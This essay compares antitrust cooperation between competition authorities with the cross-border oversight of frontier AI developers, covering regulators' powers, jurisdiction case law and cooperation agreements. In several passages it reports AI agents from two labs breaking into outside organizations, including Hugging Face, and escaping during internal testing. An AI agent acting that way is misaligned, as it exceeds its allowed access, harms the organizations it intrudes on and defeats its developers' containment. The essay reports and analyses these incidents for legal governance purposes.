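# Enforcing AI safety across borders: lessons from antitrust cooperation

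## Who enforces competition law and who oversees frontier AI

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits how companies may escape competition by colluding with rivals, merging with them or shutting them out. Competition authorities such as the European Commission, the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it. Their powers to search and compel companies mostly stop at their own borders, but the companies they deal with sell nearly everywhere. Over several decades, the authorities have therefore worked out how to warn one another of cases, exchange evidence and agree on what a company must change, though they have sometimes still reached opposite decisions.

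Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, pose a similar problem. A few firms, most of them American or Chinese, supply models to users around the world. The public bodies that regulate or investigate these firms or test their models (AI overseers) each belong to a single state or to the EU, and some of them cannot issue orders. How much they can adopt from competition authorities depends on their powers and on how similar the two fields are. Whether antitrust law lets AI companies coordinate on safety is a separate question, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines for the United States.

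### Three kinds of competition case

A cartel is an agreement among competitors, usually secret, to fix prices, rig bids, limit output or divide up customers. Nearly every competition law forbids cartels outright, and in the United States executives can go to prison for them. Because members hide the evidence, authorities depend on surprise searches and on leniency programs, which let the first company to confess escape punishment.

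Companies planning a merger must report it to the authority in advance if their sales or assets exceed a set threshold, and in most systems they must wait for an answer before completing it. The authority can clear the merger, oppose it, or accept it subject to a remedy, which is a change the companies make to resolve the concern, such as selling a factory. The European Commission has 25 working days for an initial review and about 90 more for an in-depth one. It can prohibit a deal itself, while the US agencies have to persuade a court to block it.

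Abuse of a dominant position, which US law treats as monopolization, occurs when a single powerful company uses its position to exclude rivals or exploit customers. The company might tie one product to another or refuse to supply a competitor. The authority has to define the market, then show that the company dominates it and that the conduct does harm, which can take years. National laws differ more on abuse of dominance than on cartels.

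Several authorities may examine the same company at once because each protects its own market and no world competition authority exists to take over the case. A cartel that raises prices on five continents breaks the law in many places, and a fine in one country does not stop another from imposing its own. The vitamin makers who fixed prices in the 1990s paid penalties in the United States, Canada, the EU, Australia and South Korea. A global merger can require a filing wherever the companies' local sales cross the threshold. The European Commission ruled against Google over its contract terms for Android phone makers in 2018, as did South Korea in 2021 and India in 2022.

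The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the International Competition Network, a forum of competition authorities, surveyed their members about cross-border cooperation in 2012 and 2019. OECD (2021) compares the two surveys.

### Who can act against a frontier AI developer

AI oversight is younger and far less uniform. The table shows where the main bodies stood in December 2026.

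| Overseer | Binding powers over frontier AI developers | Heaviest sanction |
|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office of the European Commission | Yes: information, access to models, mitigation, market restriction | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market |
| UK: AI Security Institute | No | None |
| US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | None |
| California: Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services | Yes: duties to publish and report | $1 million per violation |
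| New York: Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | From January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China: Cyberspace Administration, with other ministries | Yes: assessment and filing before public launch | Suspension of the service |
| South Korea: Ministry of Science and ICT | Yes, with a grace period on fines | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |

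**The EU.** The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among these risks. As The Next Web noted, the rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, so they also cover developers based in California.

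*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers in three steps. The office can first demand documents and information. If these prove insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert about systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can then request measures. Under *Article 93* (European Commission), the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to mitigate a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a provider offers commitments during a dialogue with the office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph notes that this closely resembles how the Commission settles competition cases without finding an infringement.

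The second step is evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted in July, lets evaluators request source code, model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while it runs. Their access can extend to everything the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging so that it cannot monitor the evaluators. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before opening formal proceedings. If it sees a risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement, it can order interim measures that keep a model off the market.

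The European Commission can back all three steps with fines. Its *Article 101* text caps them at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, denies access to a model or ignores a requested measure. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Christoph put 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. In competition cases, the Commission can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

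The office has hardly used these powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool, with formal powers in reserve. In October 2026 the office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents from both companies had broken into outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, and formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Staffing may limit further action, since only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in June 2026, according to Agence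 Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

**The United Kingdom.** The UK has the opposite combination. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, tests frontier models before release and employs more than a hundred technical experts, according to an October speech by AI minister Kanishka Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). But AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes this position as under threat.

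The parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identified ten gaps in UK arrangements, including the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of any power to halt a deployment. Narayan has promised to "legislate wherever necessary". *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government declined to back a bill to ban superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower measures on national security. The CMA can already investigate the same developers, with binding powers, if it suspects them of harming competition.

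**The United States.** The main federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. By November 2026, *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI gets its access through agreements with companies. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) concludes that every major US frontier lab now takes part and reports more than 40 completed assessments, but the five companies it names do not include Meta. The phrase "subject to" in its title is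 also too strong, because a company can leave the arrangement.

An executive order in June added a voluntary 30-day window for national security agencies to review the models with the strongest cyber capabilities early. It gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalized a testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. The center's independence is also in doubt because, according to PBS News, its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A foreign overseer that receives a test result from the center may therefore not know which standard the testers applied or how much political officials influenced the work.

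Binding duties come from state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework, release a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects whistleblowers. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties, but no state official can demand a model's weights or stop its release. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. That same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

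Bills before Congress range from modest to drastic. A June 2026 draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would write the federal center's role into law. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce study whether the center should become an agency of the department, and recommend any additional authority to Congress. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further by requiring developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing program before deployment. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was expected to introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The law firm Pinsent Masons thought it unlikely to advance, citing the administration's agenda and the Republican majority in Congress. That majority and the current Congress both end in January 2027, so sponsors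 will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

**China.** Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can order a service to stop and can have foreign services blocked. The assessment covers political content as well as matters such as discrimination and privacy, so passing it does not establish that a model is safe in the sense that the AI Office or AISI would mean.

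South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It places safety duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power and requires larger foreign providers to appoint a local representative. The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate companies and order them to correct violations. The maximum fine is trivial for a frontier AI developer, and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for fines. The representative requirement may matter more than the fine, since it gives the ministry someone in the country on whom it can serve orders.

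### What decides whether an antitrust lesson carries over

Parts of AI oversight resemble competition enforcement. Testing a model before release is a little like reviewing a merger, and the AI Act's binding commitments are close to a settlement in a dominance case. Four differences limit these comparisons.

Competition authorities cooperate most easily against cartels, because almost all of them treat cartels as an offense. AI overseers have no equivalent common offense. The EU enforces duties to manage systemic risk, the US federal center concentrates on national security testing, and China's rules also protect political control. Even where aims overlap, many countries lack the means to pursue them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Chinese institutions with a co-lead from Cambridge, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators. Most had fairly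 well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment relies on public information, so it may miss confidential arrangements and give published policies more credit than their results justify.

Competition authorities handle thousands of companies from many countries. An authority that asks for help this year can expect to give it the next, and cooperation depends on this reciprocity. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the advanced models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China. Requests for help would therefore go mainly to two governments, both of which treat their developers as national assets. Having so few developers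 also makes duplicate work easy to spot, because every overseer is looking at the same companies and often the same models.

Frontier AI can cause harm faster than a cartel does, and the harm can be harder to reverse. When a cartel overcharges its customers, courts can later award them damages. Merger review avoids much of the problem by making companies wait before they merge. Frontier AI mostly has no such waiting period, because neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires official approval before release. An AI agent can break into a computer system within hours, and some harm occurs during internal testing, before there is any product to review. A company can switch off a model it hosts, but once it publishes the weights, other people hold copies, and a recall order would reach few of them. An AI overseer therefore needs something closer to interim measures and the merger timetable than to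 competition procedures that take years.

Evidence about frontier AI is more likely to involve national security than evidence in a competition case. Competition files contain prices, contracts and internal emails, which are commercially sensitive but seldom classified, and a company can usually consent to their exchange. A frontier AI file may show how a model finds weaknesses in banking software or how much it helps with a biological weapon, and it may include the model's weights. The developer's home government may object to sharing such a file even if the developer consents. This problem will be smaller for documents about a company's testing procedures or governance, which resemble an ordinary competition file, so overseers could begin with those.

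## Deciding who may act against a foreign company

An authority that wants to obtain a foreign company's documents or change its behavior first needs a law that covers the company's conduct. For a long time, US courts looked mainly at where the conduct took place. In *American Banana* (1909), the Supreme Court refused to apply the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust statute, to events in Central America, although both companies were American. A cartel could therefore avoid American law by doing its business abroad.

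### Jurisdiction based on effects

That changed with *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1945), usually called *Alcoa*. A Canadian company, Aluminum Limited, had joined European producers in a cartel that ran through a Swiss company and gave each member a quota. Too many Supreme Court justices were recused for the Court to hear the case, so a federal appeals court in New York made the final decision. Judge Learned Hand held that the Sherman Act covered an agreement made abroad if its members intended to affect imports into the United States and did affect them. Once the government had proved intent, the company had to prove that there was no effect. Hand did not say how large the effect had to be. The modern effects doctrine lets a state apply its law to conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home.

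The doctrine angered governments that tolerated cartels or had helped to organize them. American procedure added to their anger, because private plaintiffs could recover three times their losses and demand far more documents from an opponent than European courts allowed.

The uranium litigation of the 1970s involved both grievances. US policy kept foreign uranium out of American reactors, and producers from Canada, Australia, South Africa, France and the UK responded by forming a cartel, with support from several of their governments. Westinghouse, an American reactor maker, had promised utilities uranium at fixed prices without buying enough to supply them. After the market price multiplied, Westinghouse announced in 1975 that it would not deliver, and the utilities sued. Westinghouse then sued 29 uranium producers for triple damages.

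A US court asked for evidence from the British mining company Rio Tinto-Zinc, and in December 1977 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to help. Lord Wilberforce observed in that case that one state's antitrust policy may be to attack exactly what another state wants to defend, as Tritell and Parisi (2012) recall in *The EC-US Cooperation Agreement*. Nine foreign producers refused to appear before the American court hearing Westinghouse's suit, and the court entered default judgments against them. In 1980 an appeals court upheld the lower court's jurisdiction and complained that the producers' governments had "subserviently" argued the case for them. The parties eventually settled.

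Several governments also passed blocking statutes, which forbid people or companies to comply with certain foreign orders or requests for evidence. Canada and Australia did so first, in 1976, to keep uranium documents from reaching the United States. The UK's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 went further. It lets a minister forbid British businesses to obey foreign trade measures that damage British trading interests, or to hand over documents held in the UK. It also stops British courts from enforcing foreign judgments for multiple damages, and lets a British company that has paid such damages sue in the UK to recover the part that exceeds the plaintiff's actual loss. In 1983 the government used the Act to stop British airlines from complying with US antitrust measures in a suit over the collapse of Laker Airways.

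France passed its own statute in July 1980. Tritell and Parisi note that Germany had instead signed an antitrust cooperation agreement with the United States in 1976.

Blocking statutes made legal conflicts between countries more expensive for companies but did not settle them. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that France's blocking statute did not take away an American court's power to order a company to produce evidence. A company could therefore face penalties in one country for obeying the other's law.

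### How far US courts consider foreign interests

Some American judges thought the effects test ignored other countries. In *Timberlane* (1976), a US lumber company accused Bank of America and others of conspiring to keep it out of the Honduran export trade. The federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed that effects on American commerce mattered but added another step. A judge should also ask whether the American interest was strong enough, compared with those of other nations, to justify applying US law. The court listed factors to weigh:

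- the degree of conflict with foreign law or policy
- the nationality of the parties and where they do business
- how far either state could secure compliance
- the size of the effects in the United States compared with those elsewhere
- whether the companies meant to harm American commerce, and whether they could foresee the harm
- how much of the conduct took place in the United States

The same court used these factors in 1984 to end the case in the defendants' favor. But critics doubted that judges could weigh one government's policy against another's, and not every court adopted the approach. The appeals court in the uranium case gave the foreign governments' objections little weight.

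The Supreme Court left much less room for such weighing in *Hartford Fire* (1993). Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs accused London reinsurers of conspiring with American insurers to restrict liability coverage in the United States. The British government told the Court that the reinsurers had acted lawfully under Parliament's system for regulating the market. The justices held, by five votes to four, that there was no "true conflict" because British law permitted the conduct but did not require it, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. In most clashes over competition policy, one country similarly forbids what another merely allows. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, would have weighed the two countries' interests much as *Timberlane* did.

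Foreign governments did better in *Empagran* (2004), which arose from the vitamin cartel of the 1990s. Buyers in Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama sued in the United States over vitamins they had bought elsewhere. Under a 1982 statute, the Sherman Act covers conduct in foreign commerce only if it has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable" effect in the United States and that effect gives rise to the claim. Germany, Canada, Japan and others warned that American triple damages would discourage cartel members from confessing under their own leniency programs. The Court held that US law did not cover foreign harm independent of the domestic harm. It reasoned that judges should read ambiguous statutes to avoid unreasonable interference with other countries' authority. When the case returned to the appeals court, the buyers argued that the cartel could not have kept prices high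 abroad without also raising them in the United States. The appeals court ruled against them because that link was too indirect.

*Hartford Fire* and *Empagran* are compatible. An American court will protect American buyers even if a foreign government objects, but it will usually leave foreign buyers to their own courts.

### The European tests

The European Community faced the same question once it began to pursue foreign cartels. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), producers from Finland, Sweden, Canada, the United States and elsewhere argued that the Commission could not fine them for agreements made outside the Community. The Court of Justice held that it could, because wherever the producers had formed their pricing agreement, they had implemented it in the Community by selling to customers there, directly or through agents and subsidiaries. An American export association objected that US law allowed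 its members to agree on export prices. The Court replied, five years before *Hartford Fire*, that US law did not require them to do so. In 1993 the Court annulled most of the Commission's decision because similar prices did not by themselves prove collusion.

The implementation test let the Court avoid endorsing the effects doctrine, but it left a gap, because a cartel whose members agree not to sell in Europe may harm European buyers without implementing anything there. The Court dealt with a similar problem in *Intel* (2017). The Commission had fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, partly for paying the Chinese computer maker Lenovo to delay and cancel laptops that used a rival's chips. Intel argued that the Commission had no jurisdiction over arrangements with a Chinese company about laptops built in China. The Court confirmed that EU law also applies if conduct will foreseeably have an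 immediate and substantial effect in the EU. Probable effects are enough, and the Commission may consider a company's worldwide strategy. The Court sent the case back on other grounds, and Intel later got the original fine annulled.

### Negative comity

Since the United States and the EU both accept effects as a basis for jurisdiction, both can claim the same case. Under negative comity, an authority undertakes to consider another party's important interests before and while it acts. This principle became part of EU-US antitrust relations through a 1991 agreement. The Commission had just gained power over large mergers, many of them involving American companies, and Competition Commissioner Leon Brittan expected the two sides to disagree eventually. According to Tritell and Parisi, Brittan proposed the agreement to avoid such conflicts.

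A recent version is Article 5 of the competition agreement that the EU and the UK signed in February 2026, printed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Cooperation on the Application of their Respective Competition Laws* (2026). Competition authorities must give "careful consideration" to each other's important interests throughout their enforcement work, but only within domestic law and as far as their own important interests allow. If one authority's action may harm the other's important interests, the authorities must make "all reasonable efforts" to accommodate each other. The agreement does not define "important interests", requires no change to domestic law, and falls outside the dispute settlement system of the EU-UK trade deal. An authority that considers the other side's objection and proceeds anyway has probably complied.

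Past cases suggest that comity changes decisions mainly when the authority that defers gives up little. In 1982, after the US Justice Department had dropped its own case against IBM, its antitrust chief urged the European Commission not to force the company to disclose how its computers connected to other equipment. No comity agreement existed yet, and the Commission continued its case. IBM settled in 1984 by promising to disclose much of this information.

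The Commission conceded more in 1997, when it reviewed Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas under the 1991 agreement. US officials warned that a prohibition could damage American defense interests. The Commission said in its decision that it had taken those concerns into account and limited its action to the civil side of the business. This was a small concession, however, because its main objections concerned commercial aircraft.

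The surveys by the OECD and the International Competition Network offer only indirect evidence of comity's effect. Their joint report, which covers cooperation in general, found that cooperation was increasing but still listed removing legal and substantive barriers among its four priorities, three decades after the EU and the United States had adopted comity. Comity's successes are also hard to count, because an authority that narrows a case after a phone call may leave no public record. On the public evidence, negative comity obliges an authority to listen and sometimes affects the scope of a case, but seldom decides whether the authority acts.

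### What brings a foreign developer under the AI Act

The EU AI Act covers foreign developers mainly on the basis of what they supply. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, it applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states the same condition. Selling access to European customers over the internet is enough. A developer with no office in Europe will normally have to appoint a representative there.

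This test is closer to *Wood Pulp* than to *Intel*, and a developer can avoid it by staying out of the market. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it withheld some Llama models from users in the EU. But a model that no European can buy may still break into a European company's computers.

South Korea's AI Basic Act would cover that case more easily, since it applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. China's 2023 rules, like the EU's, apply only when a system is supplied, so they don't cover development that stays inside a company.

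### Incidents during internal testing

The limits of the supply test became a practical concern in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations during testing. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Scannell also doubted that an agent's escape counts as putting it into service, and said that the Act's drafters had not foreseen such escapes.

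The Act's structure supports this reading. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation. The Act's central concepts concern when a product reaches the market or its users. Gori says experts have not settled what the office may do about a model its developer has not yet released. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

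A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, conceded that "we won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

This amounts to an effects doctrine, and the Act's text only partly supports it. One provision covers foreign providers and users of AI systems whose output is used in the EU. It is doubtful whether an agent's intrusion into a European server counts as "use" of its output, since the Act's preamble refers to output intended for use in the EU. The provision also refers to systems, while the duties to manage systemic risk apply to providers of general-purpose models. *Intel* does not supply the missing support, because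 the Court was interpreting competition law, which, unlike the Act, has no such exemption for products not yet on sale.

The Commission has a better argument for models that do reach the market. It told Soares that providers' duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the main stage of its training, until the model is retired. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes the same starting point from the Commission's guidelines. If a company sells a model after a serious incident in testing, the AI Office can plausibly ask whether the company managed the risk properly during development. This argument does not cover a model that never goes on sale. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face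 break-in.

Andrš argues that the Act may cover models that companies never release. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes one way this could happen. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". A general-purpose model usually needs other software around it before staff can use it, and the combination is an AI system. Under the Act's preamble, a provider's model counts as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A company that gives its staff in Europe an unreleased model to use could therefore come under the Act without selling anything.

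This argument is weaker if only employees in California use the system, because that use is hard to call "in the Union". The Act's preamble also exempts a provider's own model used for purely internal processes, so long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo accepts that testing before any deployment, internal or external, arguably falls outside the Act. On this reading, whether the Act applies depends largely on whether the company had already put the model to work or was still testing it.

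A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, drawing on EU chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research under controlled conditions from research aimed at products. By that analogy, a small model built to study deception would qualify, but one that speeds up development of the company's next product would not. The analogy gives the narrow reading some support, though Pistillo acknowledges that some scientific projects are enormous and that EU data protection law does not define research by its scale.

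The exclusion in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Act defines such testing as the temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which suggests a planned trial. That definition fits an evaluation that deliberately gives an agent access to live systems better than one meant to keep the agent in a sealed environment, even if that agent gets onto the internet.

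The lawyers therefore have the stronger argument if the model had only ever been in testing, even if its escape harmed Europeans. The Commission's case improves if the company later released the model or had already begun using it in Europe. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and it took nearly thirty years after *Wood Pulp* to endorse the effects test in *Intel*.

Meanwhile, the Commission is collecting facts that would help it under either reading. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies have changed since. Both companies have also signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check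 whether they have done so. That check would cover how the companies manage models already on the European market, an area where the AI Office has much clearer authority.

California has less of a problem with testing. As Pistillo notes, the state's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. State officials therefore do not need to show that a model reached the market before asking how a company uses it.

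A negative comity undertaking between AI overseers would mostly constrain those that can issue orders. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US federal testing center cannot. The AI Office can, and it could promise to consult American officials before acting on an incident inside a US laboratory. Under the reasoning in *Hartford Fire*, a demand from the office for better containment would create no true conflict, because no US law forbids a developer to provide it. A true conflict would arise if the US government barred developers from giving the Commission their model weights or classified test results. Such an order would work much like the blocking statutes of 1980, except that the United States would be withholding the evidence.

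## Choosing and drafting a cooperation agreement

Competition authorities can talk to each other without an agreement, and many do so for years before drafting one. They need a written agreement when they want commitments that outlast the officials who made them, or when the law requires a formal basis for what they plan to do. Five kinds of agreement are common.

| Instrument | What it binds an authority to do | How long it takes to obtain |
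|---|---|---|
| Informal contact | Nothing. Officials discuss timing, methods and public information. | No time |
| Memorandum of understanding | Nothing enforceable. It records how the authorities intend to work together. | Usually months |
| First-generation agreement | Notify, consult and consider the other side's interests. Confidential information stays put unless its provider consents. | Often years for the EU, less for the United States |
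| Second-generation agreement | The same, with permission to exchange confidential information without consent, under set conditions | Longer still if a legislature must first change the law |
| Competition chapter in a trade agreement | Keep a competition law in force and cooperate in general terms, usually outside the dispute settlement system | As long as the trade talks |

Authorities can coordinate enforcement through informal contact. After Brexit, the CMA and the European Commission could rely only on the general terms of the EU-UK trade deal and on waivers, in which companies consented to the exchange of their confidential information. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the resulting cooperation "largely informal and ad hoc". Yet *Bridging the Channel*, a client note from the law firm White & Case, reports that the two authorities carried out same-day raids on fragrance makers and,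 in a separate case, on suppliers of construction chemicals. They also announced fines over the recycling of old vehicles on the same day, according to the note.

The UK has relied on memoranda with its closest partners outside Europe. Mondaq's *UK-EU Competition Cooperation Agreement* lists the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The EU has preferred binding agreements, and has them with the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland. Only the Swiss agreement is second-generation. A 1994 law allows American antitrust agencies to make second-generation agreements, but for decades the only one they made was with Australia, in 1999.

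In a 2019 survey by the OECD and the International Competition Network, 62 competition authorities reported which legal bases for cooperation they had, how often they used them and how relevant they found them. Bilateral competition agreements were the most common basis, but they were neither the most used nor the most relevant. One likely reason is that a bilateral agreement helps only in cases involving that partner, whereas a waiver or a provision of national law can work with any partner. The survey relies on authorities' own accounts and gives a small authority with two foreign cases a year the same weight as the European Commission. Even with these limits, the results are a reason not to spend five years on a treaty before trying anything else.

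### The EU-US agreement of 1991

The agreement that Leon Brittan had proposed to head off clashes over mergers became the model for many later ones. Brittan signed it in Washington on September 23, 1991, with the US Attorney General and the chair of the FTC, and it took effect the same day. The European Court of Justice's *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (1994) summarizes its main articles:

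- Article II: each side notifies the other of enforcement measures that may affect the other's important interests.
- Article III: they exchange information on matters of mutual interest.
- Article IV: they coordinate enforcement.
- Article V: either side may ask the other to act against conduct on the other's territory that harms it (positive comity).
- Article VI: each side seeks to take the other's important interests into account when it decides on enforcement (negative comity).
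- Article VII: they consult each other.
- Article VIII: either side may withhold information if the law forbids disclosure or if disclosure would conflict with its own important interests.
- Article IX: nothing in the agreement requires a change in either side's laws.

Either side could leave on 60 days' notice, and both had to review the agreement within 24 months. Articles VIII and IX made the agreement easy to accept because the authorities did not have to share confidential information or change their existing laws.

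France sued the Commission over the agreement in December 1991, with support from Spain and the Netherlands. It argued that the Commission could negotiate international agreements but that only the Council, where the member states' governments sit, could conclude them. The Commission replied that the text was an administrative agreement, since a breach would lead only to termination and neither side had to change its laws. It also argued that because it already enforced competition law inside the Community, it had the power to make agreements on the subject.

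The Court rejected both arguments. The wording showed that the parties intended the agreement to have legal effects, so it bound the Community, which could be liable internationally if the Commission failed to carry it out. The treaty's rule on international agreements covered any binding undertaking, whatever its title. The Commission's power to decide individual cases did not allow it to bind the Community abroad, and past practice could not override the treaty. In August 1994, the Court declared the Commission's act of concluding the agreement void. It did not need to consider France's other complaints, including that the agreement broke Community competition law.

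Officials in Brussels told The Independent that they expected to revive the agreement without much trouble, and they were right. The Council and the Commission approved it together in April 1995. The mistake left the agreement's legal status in doubt for three and a half years, but the agreement kept all of its content.

### Who can sign for an AI overseer

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the 1994 judgment applies to it almost unchanged. The power to fine a developer does not allow the Commission to bind the EU to an agreement with a foreign overseer. The EU-UK competition agreement followed the correct procedure. The Council's decision, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, authorized signature in November 2025, "subject to its conclusion at a later date". The European Parliament's *EU–UK Agreement regarding cooperation on the application of their respective competition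 laws* records that the Council could then conclude the agreement only with Parliament's consent. A binding agreement on AI would almost certainly need that consent too, because the EU treaties require it in fields where Parliament legislates jointly with the Council, as it did for the AI Act.

Calling the document a memorandum does not remove the risk of annulment. In 2016 the Court annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding text with Switzerland about Swiss payments to newer EU members, because the Council had not approved the final version. A purely technical arrangement between departments is safer, but the Court has not clearly defined where such arrangements end and policy commitments begin. An AI Office official who wants to promise a foreign government restraint in enforcement should assume that the Council has to agree.

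In the UK, the AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and ministers are accountable for the agreements it signs. A memorandum needs no vote, but the government must present a treaty to Parliament before ratifying it.

The United States faces a different difficulty because its federal testing center has no enforcement powers to commit to a cooperation agreement. The executive branch can conclude such an agreement without the Senate, as it did in 1991. California has some enforcement powers, and New York soon will, but the Constitution forbids a state to enter into an agreement with a foreign power unless Congress consents. Courts have allowed some agreements without that consent. In 2020 a federal judge upheld California's agreement with Quebec to link their carbon markets, which the first Trump administration had challenged. A modest memorandum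 between California and the Commission on incident reports might survive on similar reasoning, but it might also attract a lawsuit, since the Justice Department already has orders to challenge state AI laws.

### The EU-UK agreement of 2026

The EU and the UK took two years and eight months to get from a negotiating mandate to a signed competition cooperation agreement, even though their authorities already worked together closely under laws with a common origin. Their December 2020 trade deal allowed for a separate competition agreement, but political disputes over the trade deal delayed the talks, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *EU UK Competition Cooperation Agreement signed* (2026). The EU authorized the talks in June 2023, negotiators finished in October 2024, the Commission proposed the text for approval in May 2025, and the two sides signed on February 25, 2026. In *UK-EU Competition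 Cooperation Agreement* (2026), Business Secretary Peter Kyle called the agreement the first supplement to the trade deal since 2021.

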